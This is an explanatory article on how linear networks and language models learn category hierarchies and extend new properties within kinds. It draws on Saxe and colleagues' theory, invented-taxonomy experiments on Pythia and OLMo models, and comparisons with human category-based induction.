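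The order does not depend on the choice of example. Saxe and colleagues also analysed data from a simple model of evolution, in which each property starts at the root of a family tree and has a small chance of changing along every branch. They proved that broader distinctions in such data have larger singular values, so a network with a hidden layer learns them first.

The network learns categories with larger singular values first, even when they aren't the broadest. A category in the middle of the tree can have the largest singular value if items in neighbouring categories tend to have opposite properties. This may help explain why people learn names such as "bird" more quickly than broader ones such as "animal" or narrower ones such as "robin".

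### How a new property spreads

Suppose the network has learned the table and is then trained on a new property of the canary. Saxe and colleagues model this with a procedure from Rogers and McClelland, which adds an output unit for the property and trains only the weights from the hidden layer to that unit, so that the network's outputs for the properties it has already learned don't change.

Call the new weights *w*, and let hᵢ be the hidden activity for item *i*, here the canary. The target output is 1 and the weights start at zero. Each training step changes them by an amount proportional to

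(1 − w·hᵢ) hᵢ

Every change points in the direction of hᵢ, so *w* is always a multiple of hᵢ. Training stops when the output w·hᵢ reaches 1, which happens at w = hᵢ/|hᵢ|². For any other item *j*, the network then predicts the new property with strength

w·hⱼ = hⱼ·hᵢ / |hᵢ|²

This is the projection rule. The new property reaches other items in proportion to how much their hidden activity overlaps with the canary's.

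The theory also gives the hidden activity. Apart from a rotation, which doesn't affect overlaps, an item's coordinate on each mode is √a · v. After full training, a = s, and the coordinates are:

| Item | All items | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon | Oak against rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Oak | 0.81 | −0.66 | 0 | 0.71 |
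| Rose | 0.81 | −0.66 | 0 | −0.71 |

The canary's overlap with itself is √7/4 + √3/4 + 1/2 ≈ 1.594. Its overlap with the salmon is √7/4 + √3/4 − 1/2 ≈ 0.594, and with either the oak or the rose it is √7/4 − √3/4 ≈ 0.228. Dividing these overlaps by 1.594 gives 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for both the oak and the rose.

The same calculation with fewer modes shows what happens if the network meets the new fact earlier in training:

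| Modes learned | Canary | Salmon | Oak or rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, and animals against plants | 1 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

When the network has learned only the first two modes, it over-generalises within the kind. It extends anything it learns about the canary to the salmon at full strength, because it cannot yet distinguish them, but extends little to the plants. Extending a property from one item to others is called property induction, and the network's inductions become narrower with training. Children's inductions change in a similar way. A young child who learns that a canary is warm-blooded may extend this to distantly related things, while an older child extends it only to closer relatives. The resemblance is only qualitative, since the theory doesn't predict the age at which a particular child's inductions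 will narrow.

The middle row is idealised, because the S-shaped curves overlap somewhat. With the starting strength of 0.0001 used above, the values at t = 3.7τ are about 0.88 for the salmon and 0.22 for the oak. Smaller starting weights separate the stages more cleanly.

The network extends the new property to the salmon and the oak much less than counting shared properties would suggest. The salmon has two of the canary's three properties and the oak has one, which would give projections of 0.67 and 0.33. The network's projections are lower because part of what it has learned about similarity is in the weights after the hidden layer, and only the part in the weights before that layer affects how the new property generalises.

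A similar rule covers a new item with a familiar property. Saxe and colleagues call the new item a "blick" and teach the network only that it can move. This time, training changes only the weights from the new item to the hidden layer. In the four-item example, the fully trained network then in effect treats the blick as an animal of unknown type, predicting "can grow" at 0.79, "can fly" and "can swim" at 0.50 each, and "has roots" at −0.21.

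### Why the shallow network does not project

The shallow network can learn the same table perfectly, so no test on the table's 28 entries could distinguish the two trained networks. They differ when they learn a new property. In the shallow network, each item has its own separate weight to the new output unit. Training on the canary changes each weight in proportion to its input, and the inputs for the salmon, oak and rose are 0, so only the canary's weight changes and the prediction for every other item stays at 0. The fully connected network of Mitchell and Bowers failed on odd numbers for much the same reason.

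The shallow network would project properties from one item to another if similar items had similar inputs. By the derivation above, the projection from item i to item j would then be xⱼ·xᵢ/|xᵢ|², the overlap between their inputs. But whoever encoded the items would have supplied that similarity. A network with a hidden layer can learn which items are similar from the table of properties, even if their inputs have no similarity.

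A hidden layer alone isn't enough, though. A network with four hidden units can also get all 28 entries right if its first set of weights copies the input, so that each item activates its own hidden unit, and its second set contains the whole table. But the items' hidden activities then don't overlap, so the network projects nothing from the canary to the salmon.

Training from small starting weights avoids this solution. Saxe and colleagues show that such training finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still fit the table. In the example, that sum is about 12.8, compared with 16 for the copying network. Two networks that start from different small random weights therefore end up with nearly identical internal similarities between items, even though their individual hidden units behave differently. When Saxe and colleagues started from large random weights, the networks still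 learned the table, but their internal similarities differed from one network to the next.

The bias towards kinds therefore comes from the training data, which supply the categories, the architecture, which supplies a layer in which items can share a representation, and the small starting weights, which ensure that they do. Saxe and colleagues emphasise that little of this is specific to trees. Some Bayesian models of how people learn categories start with a list of possible structures, such as trees, rings and orderings, and choose among them. The linear network needs no such list, and they showed that it can represent all of these structures in its hidden layer. We think this is good evidence that a designer doesn't have to build in a taxonomy, but does have to choose an architecture and a training procedure that will learn one.

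### When a group counts as a kind

Copper supports projection and the men in a room do not, as the first section explained. The theory offers a precise version of this contrast for a world with many items and properties. Suppose there are Nₒ items and N_f properties, and that an item has any given property with a low probability *q*. Within this noise there is a group of Kₒ items that have a particular set of K_f properties with a higher probability *p*. Saxe and colleagues define the coherence of the group as

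C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

The first factor measures how clearly the group's properties stand out from the noise, and the second measures the size of the group relative to its surroundings. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. As C rises above 1, the network recovers the category better.

With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a group of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, which is above the threshold, while a group of 30 items that share 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, which is below it. A set of things that share only one or two properties would usually fall far below the threshold, even if its name sounds natural.

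Whether the network treats two items as similar also depends on the rest of the table. Saxe and colleagues added one property to the four-item example, which one might call "brightly coloured", shared by the canary and the rose. The finer modes then grouped the canary with the rose and the salmon with the oak.

By the projection rule, a new property of the canary would then reach the rose at 0.26 instead of 0.14, and the salmon at 0.29 instead of 0.37, even though the salmon's own properties haven't changed. Predicting how far a fact will spread therefore requires knowing more than the properties of the two items.

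### What the theory assumes

The formulas for the learning curves require a low learning rate and small starting weights, so that the network begins with almost no knowledge. Each mode must also start with about the same strength in both sets of weights. Saxe and colleagues say that the solution does not describe a network that already contains substantial knowledge. This matters for pretrained models, which learn new facts on top of many old ones.

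There is some evidence that the starting point matters in practice. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) used a similar task with items and their attributes. Networks learned the broad categories first, both with gradient descent and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the best of many candidate networks. But networks conditioned by simulated evolution learned markedly differently.

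The calculation also assumes that inputs don't overlap, as in the example. Real inputs usually overlap; canaries and robins, for example, look alike. Saxe and colleagues examined a special case and found that overlap can speed up learning or slow it down, depending on whether the visible similarities match the distinctions the network has to learn.

The hidden layer must also have enough units. As *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* explains, a network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only the strongest modes. In the four-item example, a network with two hidden units would never learn to tell the canary from the salmon, so it would extend every new property from one to the other at full strength.

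The projection rule also assumes that learning a new fact changes only the weights of the new property. Ordinary training usually changes all the weights together, so learning about the canary could also alter the hidden activity that the projection depends on.

The most obvious restriction is linearity. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that a linear network can account for only a small part of what people do with concepts. It cannot, for example, make a prediction depend on context or keep track of who did what to whom. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the approach to networks of ReLU units, analysing how they learn features by calculating the training of linear modules. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) studies when linear networks can combine facts, and explains why a network may learn two premises and still fail to produce the conclusion.

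None of this shows that the theory holds for transformers, which are nonlinear and learn from text instead of tables. But one of its predictions seems to carry over. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught language models about invented things, then reconstructed the tree of categories from the models' internal representations.

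## An invented taxonomy taught to language models

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether a language model that learns a new property of one thing extends it to other things of the same kind, and what strengthens or weakens this effect. They relied on experiments because nobody can yet solve a language model's training mathematically, as Saxe and colleagues did for a linear network. That network received its items and properties in a table, whereas a language model has to find categories in ordinary sentences.

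Generalisation is hard to test with real kinds. If a language model predicts that sparrows share some property of robins, it may have generalised from robins, or its training text may have contained that fact about sparrows. Psychologists who study people can avoid part of this problem by asking about a property that is new to the participants, but the categories have to be familiar, and nobody can measure how much experience each participant has had with them. With a language model, an experimenter can invent both the categories and the properties, and can count every sentence about them.

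### Eight things that do not exist

Sobotka and colleagues invented eight things and named them with pronounceable non-words such as "bisder" and "ruper". A property is an invented verb followed by an invented adverb, as in "bisder chubbles bragely". The eight things form a three-level binary tree: a root covers all of them, two groups contain four each, and four pairs contain two each. Each of these seven nodes carries two properties, which everything beneath it inherits. Each thing therefore has six of these shared properties, and things that are closer in the tree have more of them in common:

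| Relation to a given thing | Number of such things | Shared properties in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Same group of four, different pair | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Other group of four | 4 | 2 of 6 |

No sentence in the training text mentions a pair or a group, so the categories exist only in the pattern of who shares what.

One thing, for example bisder, also has a "probe" property that nothing else has. Its partner, ruper, is the target. The training text never combines ruper with the probe, and the test is whether the model will. Each of the six things outside the pair has its own "control" property, which the text also never combines with ruper.

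The experiments continued the pretraining of existing models. Most used Pythia, a family of open models that were all trained on the same text in the same order, in sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Others used OLMo 2, another open family, at 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Each training batch contained 32 sequences of text. For the first 5,000 steps, 28 of these came from the model's original training data and 4 contained the invented facts, with one sequence for each level of the tree and one for the probe and the controls. The invented facts made up about 2–4% of the tokens (words and word fragments) in each of these batches. Training then continued for another 5,000 steps on ordinary text alone.

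The invented world consists of 55 facts, of which 48 assign shared properties and 7 assign the probe and the controls. The wording came from 30 sentence templates, ranging from a bare statement to phrases like "Research confirms that", so a model could not succeed by memorising a single phrasing.

### The induction advantage

To test a model, Sobotka and colleagues gave it a sentence about ruper up to the verb, and recorded the probability of each adverb that could come next. They used 12 templates, 10 of which had not appeared in training. They summarised the results in a number called the induction advantage:

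induction advantage = average over templates of [ log p(probe | target) − average over controls of log p(control | target) ]

Here p(probe | target) is the probability that the model gives to the probe property when the sentence is about the target.

For example, suppose that in one template the model gives the probe a probability of 0.02 for ruper, and gives three of the controls 0.004 and the other three 0.001. The natural logarithm of 0.02 is −3.91, and the logarithms of the control probabilities average −6.21. The difference is 2.30, the logarithm of 10, so the model rates the probe as ten times as likely as a typical control. If a second template gives all seven properties the same probability, its difference is 0, and the induction advantage, averaged over both templates, is 1.15, or a factor of about 3.2.

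An induction advantage of zero means the model doesn't favour the property of ruper's partner over the properties of things outside the pair. Because the score depends on a ratio, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.002 give the same result as 0.0002 and 0.00002, so a high score doesn't mean the model would often produce the sentence "ruper chubbles bragely". The score also averages over near and distant relatives, so it can't show whether induction weakens gradually with distance in the tree.

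### Properties spread within a kind

In both Pythia (160 million weights) and OLMo 2 (1 billion), the facts in the training text became the most probable. For ruper, the probe was the next most probable, well above the controls. The models were trained only to predict the next token. Each result is an average over three random seeds, and each seed used new invented words in new positions in the tree, so an accidental resemblance between two names is unlikely to explain the results.

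Sobotka and colleagues then removed the shared properties and kept everything else, and the difference between the probe and the controls disappeared. This is the most informative result in the study because it rules out explanations that don't involve the categories. If the sentence templates or some peculiarity of the probe had produced the difference, it would have remained.

Once the invented facts stopped appearing at step 5,000, the models lost both the facts and the generalisation within a few hundred steps.

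The models' internal activity also reflected the categories. Sobotka and colleagues recorded a middle layer's activity at the end of each name. The deeper two names' shared category was in the tree, the more similar their activity was, as the theory of the linear network predicts. A clustering procedure that matched the eight names into pairs and then matched the pairs recovered the tree perfectly for OLMo 2 and almost perfectly for Pythia. It failed for the same models before they were given the invented facts.

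This procedure always produces a balanced tree, so it would have found the right shape whatever the model had learned. But it could have put the names in the wrong places. Eight names fit into such a tree in 315 different ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, although each published tree comes from a single seed.

The induction advantage mostly rose with the amount of pretraining a model had received. Sobotka and colleagues taught the same taxonomy, at the same learning rate, to versions of each model saved at different points in pretraining, from the untrained network to the finished one. The pretraining text could not have contained the invented categories, so it must have contributed something more general. This might be a tendency to represent things by what they have in common, which would be a learned prior about kinds. But a model with more pretraining may also be better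 at working out which word in a sentence is the subject, and the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

### Why larger models generalised less

By contrast, the induction advantage fell as the number of weights increased, with the invented text held the same. Among the Pythia models, the advantage was highest at 70 million weights, and in OLMo 2 it was higher at 1 billion than at 7 billion. The trend was clearest between the smallest and largest models, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend for OLMo 2.

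Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise the facts too quickly to need the categories. A small model that can't fit every fact separately in the time available can reduce its errors faster by representing bisder and ruper alike, because whatever it learns about one also improves its predictions about the other. A large model may fit each fact separately before a shared representation becomes useful. Limited storage space probably doesn't explain the difference, since 55 facts are very few even for the smallest model.

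If this is right, larger models should memorise faster and, from early in training, generalise less. The larger Pythia models did learn the stated facts sooner, and their induction advantage was already lower over the first 1,000 steps. But model size could produce both results without faster memorisation causing the weaker generalisation. A stronger test would be to speed up or slow down memorisation in a model of fixed size and check whether its generalisation changes.

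Another weakness of the comparison between sizes is that each model kept the learning rate of its original training run, and developers usually choose lower rates for larger models. A lower rate would tend to slow memorisation, so it can't easily explain why the larger models memorised faster, but it might have contributed to their weaker induction.

Weaker induction is also not clearly a failure here. All 5,000 batches contained facts about ruper, and none of those facts mentioned the probe property. Fitting this text very closely would do little to make a model favour the probe over the controls, since neither ever follows ruper's name. The larger models may have represented the categories well but used them less. Comparing the reconstructed trees across model sizes would help settle this, but the published trees cover only one size in each family.

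Other research gives partial support to the memorisation account. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports that, among small transformers, the smaller ones extrapolated rules of arithmetic but failed to memorise facts, while the larger ones did the reverse. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained language models from scratch on networks of facts about people, places and other things. They then tested the models on missing facts that followed from those in the training data. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. After long training, models of intermediate size had the lowest error on the missing facts, and the best size grew with the number of facts in the training data.

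Wang and colleagues also argue that larger models can match the best result if training stops before they overfit. Overfitting late in training can't fully explain the results on the invented taxonomy, where the larger models were already generalising less within the first 1,000 steps.

Results for rare material show the opposite. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text with new tasks added at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. A simplified network shows why, since it has room for only a limited number of features and performs best when it keeps those with the highest product of frequency and strength.

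Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by frequency, the common task's first four features score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all higher than the rare task's best feature at 0.05. A network therefore needs room for five features before it learns anything about the rare task. Huang and colleagues also found that small networks learned a rare task briefly after each encounter and lost it before the next, while large networks retained it and built on it.

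These findings are compatible with the taxonomy experiments, in which the invented facts appeared in every batch, so even a small model had no time to forget them. A larger model might therefore generalise better than a smaller one when facts are as rare as most are in real text. Sobotka and colleagues tried spacing the facts further apart, but their models then failed to memorise them, which left nothing to generalise from. They also suggest that larger models may need more exposure before they rely on categories, and they haven't yet varied model size and the amount of data together. Their result is evidence that increasing model size weakens property induction when the facts are few and frequent, but not that it does so in general.

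### When categories conflict

To imitate changes in categories, such as when biologists reclassify a species, Sobotka and colleagues taught models one taxonomy and then a second that put the same eight names into different groups. The models gradually lost the old grouping. They also generalised less well along the new grouping than models that started from the same checkpoint and trained for the same number of steps on the second taxonomy but never saw the first. The two sets of models differed only in their earlier exposure, so this is good evidence that old categories interfere with new ones, though longer training might close the gap.

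Examples in the prompt changed the models' generalisations more easily. In one experiment, the models learned only the shared properties in training, and the probe and control properties appeared only in the prompt. After a few repetitions of these facts, the models favoured the probe for the other member of the pair. They could therefore apply categories stored in their weights to a property that was new in the prompt.

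In another experiment, the model had learned in training to pair one thing with a second, but the prompt described a taxonomy that paired it with a third. As the prompt repeated this description, the model's preference shifted from the second to the third. Both experiments used models with 1 billion weights, because the Pythia model with 160 million could not even copy a property from the prompt to a later mention of the same name.

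A prompt may not be able to override every category. The taxonomy in the weights was small and recent, and the prompt set out its entire replacement. *ICLR* (2025), a study of in-context learning, gave language models prompts that arranged familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" in an arbitrary grid. With enough examples, the models' internal representations of these words suddenly reorganised to match the grid. When the words were days of the week, the structure given in the prompt was still detectable, but it did not displace the relations learned in pretraining. Like weekdays, categories that people use constantly are probably harder to override than bisder and ruper.

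### Small trees and frequent facts

The invented taxonomy is small, balanced and free of exceptions, whereas real categories vary in size, overlap, and include members that lack the usual properties, such as birds that can't fly. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge this but say they needed this control to separate generalisation from recall. They expect a larger or noisier taxonomy to weaken the effect but not reverse it, because the effect depends only on things sharing properties, and the theory of the linear network predicts the same effect for any hierarchical data.

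This reply is convincing for noise and size, though nobody has yet checked it. It is less convincing for overlap. A whale shares some properties with cows and others with sharks, and which it resembles more depends on the property. In the linear network, adding a single property that cut across the tree changed which things the network extended a new fact to. The experiments also tested only the easiest kind of induction, between two things with exactly the same shared properties, whereas robins and sparrows have much in common but also differ in many ways.

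The invented facts also appeared more often and more regularly than most facts do in real text. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the experiment on one Pythia model with batches of 1,024 sequences, as in its original training, so that the invented facts made up only about 0.06–0.13% of each batch. The model still favoured the probe over the controls, but it learned the distinction more slowly and gave all the invented properties lower probabilities. The effect can therefore occur when the facts are a tiny share of the text, but every batch still contained them, so this check did not test whether it occurs when they are far apart.

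### Categories from the company words keep

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that language models don't need special machinery for hierarchies to produce the clustering result, because the statistics of text are enough. They started from WordNet, a large database that links specific concepts to general ones ("an owl is a bird"). They counted how often pairs of words appear near each other in text and corrected for how common each word is. On average, this corrected co-occurrence fell roughly exponentially with the distance between the two words in WordNet.

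That pattern has consequences for word2vec, a simple method that represents each word by a list of numbers learned from its neighbours in text. The main directions in which these representations vary are, to a good approximation, the strongest patterns in the table of co-occurrences. Consider four words, canary, salmon, oak and rose, with invented scores: 1 for each word with itself, *s* for two animals or two plants, and *t* for an animal with a plant. The strength of each pattern is then:

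| Pattern | Strength | With s = 0.5 and t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| What all four words share | 1 + s + 2t | 2 |
| Animals against plants | 1 + s − 2t | 1 |
| Canary against salmon, or oak against rose | 1 − s | 0.5 |

The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the finer distinctions whenever words of the same kind appear together more often than words of different kinds (*s* > *t*). Nava and Wyart proved a general version of this for balanced binary trees. They sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and found the predicted patterns in word2vec. They also found them in the vectors that Gemma 2B, a Google language model, uses to turn its internal state into scores for the next token. In both cases the match was far better than when they shuffled the words.

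Park and colleagues had earlier found that the vector for a general concept such as "animal" is almost at right angles to the vector that must be added to it to get "bird". They explained this by its usefulness, since a model could then change the type of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in representations built from co-occurrence alone. The arrangement may still be useful to the model, but its presence is no longer good evidence that it arose for that purpose.

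Text can also produce structures other than trees in this way. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) applies the same approach to words whose co-occurrence depends on a continuous quantity. Nava and Wyart give the examples of season, for months, and location, for cities.

Nava and Wyart point out that the theory applies directly to word2vec and not to the training of transformers. They showed a resemblance in Gemma but didn't derive it from how the model learned. The taxonomy experiments help fill this gap because they followed transformers through training on text with a known structure. They also suggest that the theory's starting assumption could be weaker. Each of the sequences about the tree mentioned all eight names in random order, so bisder appeared near ruper no more often than near any other name. The two names were alike only in the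 properties that accompanied them. Related words therefore don't need to appear together for a tree to form, as long as they appear in similar contexts.

### Predicting how far a new fact will spread

Suppose a developer is about to train a model on a new fact about one thing and wants to know which other predictions will change. The developer most needs to know what that thing shares with others in the training data, because in the taxonomy experiments new facts did not spread along the categories without shared properties. The developer would also need to know how often the supporting facts appear, whether they will continue to appear, and whether the model has already learned a conflicting grouping.

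*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) covers a case with little shared structure to exploit. Its experiments fine-tuned a language model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes, with their identifiers. The identifiers are essentially arbitrary codes, so knowing one is little help in guessing another. The model got all the unseen terms wrong before fine-tuning and only 5.8% right afterwards. For most of the terms it got right, it had occasionally produced the correct code before fine-tuning when sampled many times. Fine-tuning seems mainly to have brought out knowledge that the model already had.

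Few people can count what each thing in real pretraining data shares with every other, but they can examine the model instead. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took familiar relations, such as the continent on which a place lies, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. For example, if "crab" stands for Europe, the model learns that the emblem of Paris in a certain novel shows a crab. They then tested whether the model chooses "crab" for Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

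Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze also measured how well a linear classifier could read the original answer, here the continent, from the model's internal activity for each place name. Across 70 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92, in each of 11 models, with how well the new relation later generalised to unseen members. The model's accuracy in stating the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. A model can thus give the right continent for Munich and still fail to use it when learning something new. The classifier also gave some indication of which mistakes the fine-tuned models would make. Its three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of their errors, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled.

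These are correlations between relations, so they don't prove that linear structure causes the spread. But a developer can take the measurement before any fine-tuning, as a forecast requires. The correlations also fit the projection rule of the linear network, where a new property spreads through overlap in internal activity rather than through facts the network can recite.

A new fact can also spread in ways unrelated to its subject's kind. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,320 short, mostly peculiar texts, one at a time. After learning from one text that people associate joy with vermilion, a model began to give vermilion as the colour of polluted water and of human skin. The word spread to other questions about colour, but much less to questions about jobs or countries.

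The best predictor of this spread was the probability the model gave the key word in its context before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the word spread to other questions, and when it was higher, the word spread very little. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in three families of models. A forecaster should therefore check how improbable a new fact is under the model, as well as which things resemble the fact's subject.

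These measurements still leave open which grouping a model will follow when it learns one fact about one thing. Mehri and Schütze grouped 300 towns by region, official language, latitude, longitude, elevation and population. A new fact about the Swedish town of Kiruna could spread to other towns along any of these groupings. Their fine-tuning data included at least four examples for each label, which helped to indicate the intended grouping. A developer who adds a single fact provides no such indication, and would have to find out which grouping the model tends to follow.

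## Judgements about real animals, compared with people's

We can find out which grouping a model tends to follow by asking it about things it already knows. Psychologists have long done this with people. For example, they tell someone that robins have sesamoid bones and ask how likely it is that sparrows have them too. They call properties like this one, which are unfamiliar to most people, "blank". Researchers have since asked language models similar questions and compared their answers with people's.

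### How people judge these arguments

*Category-based induction* (Osherson, Smith and colleagues, 1990) describes 13 patterns in people's judgements. It presents each question as an argument with premises and a conclusion. For example, "robin → sparrow" is short for "robins have property P, therefore sparrows have property P".

People more readily extend a property from robins to sparrows than from robins to penguins, because robins are more like sparrows than penguins (premise similarity). They more readily extend a property to all birds from robins than from penguins, because robins are more typical birds (premise typicality). They find robins and eagles together stronger evidence about all birds than robins and sparrows, because robins and eagles are less alike (premise diversity). They also find robins and sparrows together stronger evidence about all birds than robins alone (premise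 monotonicity).

The similarity-coverage model, which Osherson and colleagues proposed to explain these patterns, adds two quantities. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, write the strength of an argument with premises P and a specific conclusion *c* as

strength = α · max sim(p, c) + (1 − α) · (1/n) Σᵢ max sim(p, cᵢ)

The first term is the similarity between the conclusion and the premise closest to it. The second term, coverage, takes the smallest category that contains all the premises and the conclusion, finds how similar each of its *n* members cᵢ is to the closest premise, and averages the results. α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. If the conclusion is about the whole category, only coverage counts.

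Suppose there are only four birds, with these invented similarities:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Eagle | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sparrow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Eagle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Penguin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The coverage of "robin" is (1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.3)/4 ≈ 0.68. With α = 0.5, the strength of robin → sparrow is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.675 ≈ 0.79. The formula reproduces all four patterns:

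| Pattern | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robin → sparrow: 0.79 | robin → penguin: 0.49 |
| Typicality | robin → birds: 0.68 | penguin → birds: 0.48 |
| Diversity | robin, eagle → birds: 0.80 | robin, sparrow → birds: 0.70 |
| Monotonicity | robin, sparrow → birds: 0.70 | robin → birds: 0.68 |

Adding sparrows to robins hardly helps, because robins already cover sparrows well.

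The formula describes how people judge, even when they judge wrongly. It gives robin → birds a higher score (0.68) than robin → penguin (0.49), although penguins must have the property if all birds do. People often make the same mistake, known as the inclusion fallacy.

An extra premise can also weaken an argument. People tend to rate fly → bee as stronger than fly, orangutan → bee, a pattern called non-monotonicity. In the model, adding the orangutan enlarges the smallest shared category from insects to animals, and the two premises cover animals less well than the fly alone covers insects. The same happens if we add a rabbit to robin → sparrow. Suppose the animals are the four birds, a rabbit, a frog, a trout and a beetle, and the last four have a similarity of 0.1 to each bird and 0.2 to one another. Coverage then falls from 0.68 to 0.54, and the strength of the argument falls from 0.79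 to 0.72.

The first term resembles the linear network's projection rule, which spreads a property from one item to another according to their overlap. That rule has no counterpart to coverage, so following it alone would not lead a learner to respond to the rabbit.

### Tests on earlier language models

*Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) used more than 12,000 arguments to test whether a conclusion about a whole category becomes more probable after a premise about a typical member than after one about an atypical member. The probability of a sentence also depends on its wording, so *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) changed the method to avoid this problem.

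Misra and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three models trained to fill in missing words, to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. On properties that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models scored 0.78 to 0.79 on F1, an accuracy measure on which chance was 0.66. The researchers then trained a model on a new fact such as "a robin can dax" and recorded the probability it assigned to the same claim about other animals. They restored the original weights before the next trial.

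The models preferred to extend the property to animals of the same category. The comparison animals included the animals from other categories that the model represented as most similar to the premise animals, so the preference is harder to explain by general similarity. However, the first stage had already trained the models to judge which things have which properties, and this may have strengthened the preference. Sobotka and colleagues avoided this problem by training their models only to predict the next token.

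Han and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 of the 13 patterns. They generated 792 pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, and asked 110 people and both models which argument in a pair was stronger. GPT-4 reliably chose the predicted argument for similarity, typicality, monotonicity and specificity (narrower conclusions make stronger arguments). People mostly made the same choices. GPT-3.5 seemed to respond largely to superficial features such as the order of the two arguments.

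GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on non-monotonicity. For specific conclusions, such as the one about bees, it preferred the argument with the extra premise in all three domains, while people preferred the shorter argument for birds and vehicles. GPT-4's written explanations often included the claim that more examples make a conclusion stronger.

Han and colleagues suggest that people assume a helpful speaker chose the premises. Someone who wanted to convey that all birds have a property would mention crows and peacocks, but would have no reason to mention rabbits. If this explanation is right, GPT-4's judgements did not account for how the premises had been chosen.

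The results for diversity are harder to interpret, because the people in this experiment did not show the effect that Osherson and colleagues had reported, while GPT-4 did for conclusions about all mammals and all birds. GPT-4 may have learned about the effect from psychology papers in its training data, though the experiment cannot test this.

In a second experiment, people and models rated 1,168 arguments one at a time. As a benchmark, Han and colleagues applied the similarity-coverage model to people's similarity ratings. For specific conclusions, GPT-4 predicted people's judgements nearly as well as this benchmark. It did worse for conclusions about a whole category, and its ratings of single-premise arguments about all mammals did not correlate with people's.

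Han and colleagues also put each language model's own similarity ratings into the formula, with α = 0.5, to see whether errors came from the model's knowledge of the animals or from how it used that knowledge. For specific conclusions, the formula with GPT-3.5's ratings predicted people's judgements better than GPT-3.5's direct answers did in four of six sets of arguments, and worse in none. GPT-3.5 therefore had more useful information about similarity than its answers showed. The formula helped GPT-4 less, improving predictions in three sets and worsening them in two.

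### Category membership or similarity

A model could extend a property from robins to sparrows because both are birds or because the two are similar. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tried to separate these explanations in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*. They asked four models with 2 to 9 billion weights questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. A model that relied only on category membership would extend the property equally to every member of the category. People, by contrast, extend a property of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, although they agree that both are birds, as the psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998.

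The test used 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, and 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. Half of the non-members were similar to the category and half were not. Rodriguez and colleagues measured similarity from text and, separately, from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By the second measure, bees are more similar to the category of birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

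The models' answers agreed with category membership in 79% to 90% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Their probability of answering "yes" also rose with similarity. The correlation was 0.59 to 0.68 for the similarity measure based on people's choices and 0.26 to 0.42 for the one based on text. These correlations probably overstate the separate effect of similarity, because members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are. A better test compares members only with members and non-members only with non-members. Within each group, similarity still raised the probability of "yes" on average, but membership usually determined whether it was above one half.

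Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of a model's internal activity that encodes whether one thing is a kind of another. Suppose the model has correctly answered "no" when asked whether orchids are daxable, given that birds are. The experimenter replaces part of its activity with the corresponding part from the same question about robins. If that part encodes category membership, the answer about orchids should change to "yes". Distributed alignment search learns which part to replace, and its score is the share of cases in which the answer matches the prediction.

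In one version, they trained the search only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so membership and similarity always agreed. They then tested it on cue conflicts, where the two cues point to different answers, such as dissimilar members and similar non-members. The score fell substantially in all four models, which suggests that the search had relied on similarity.

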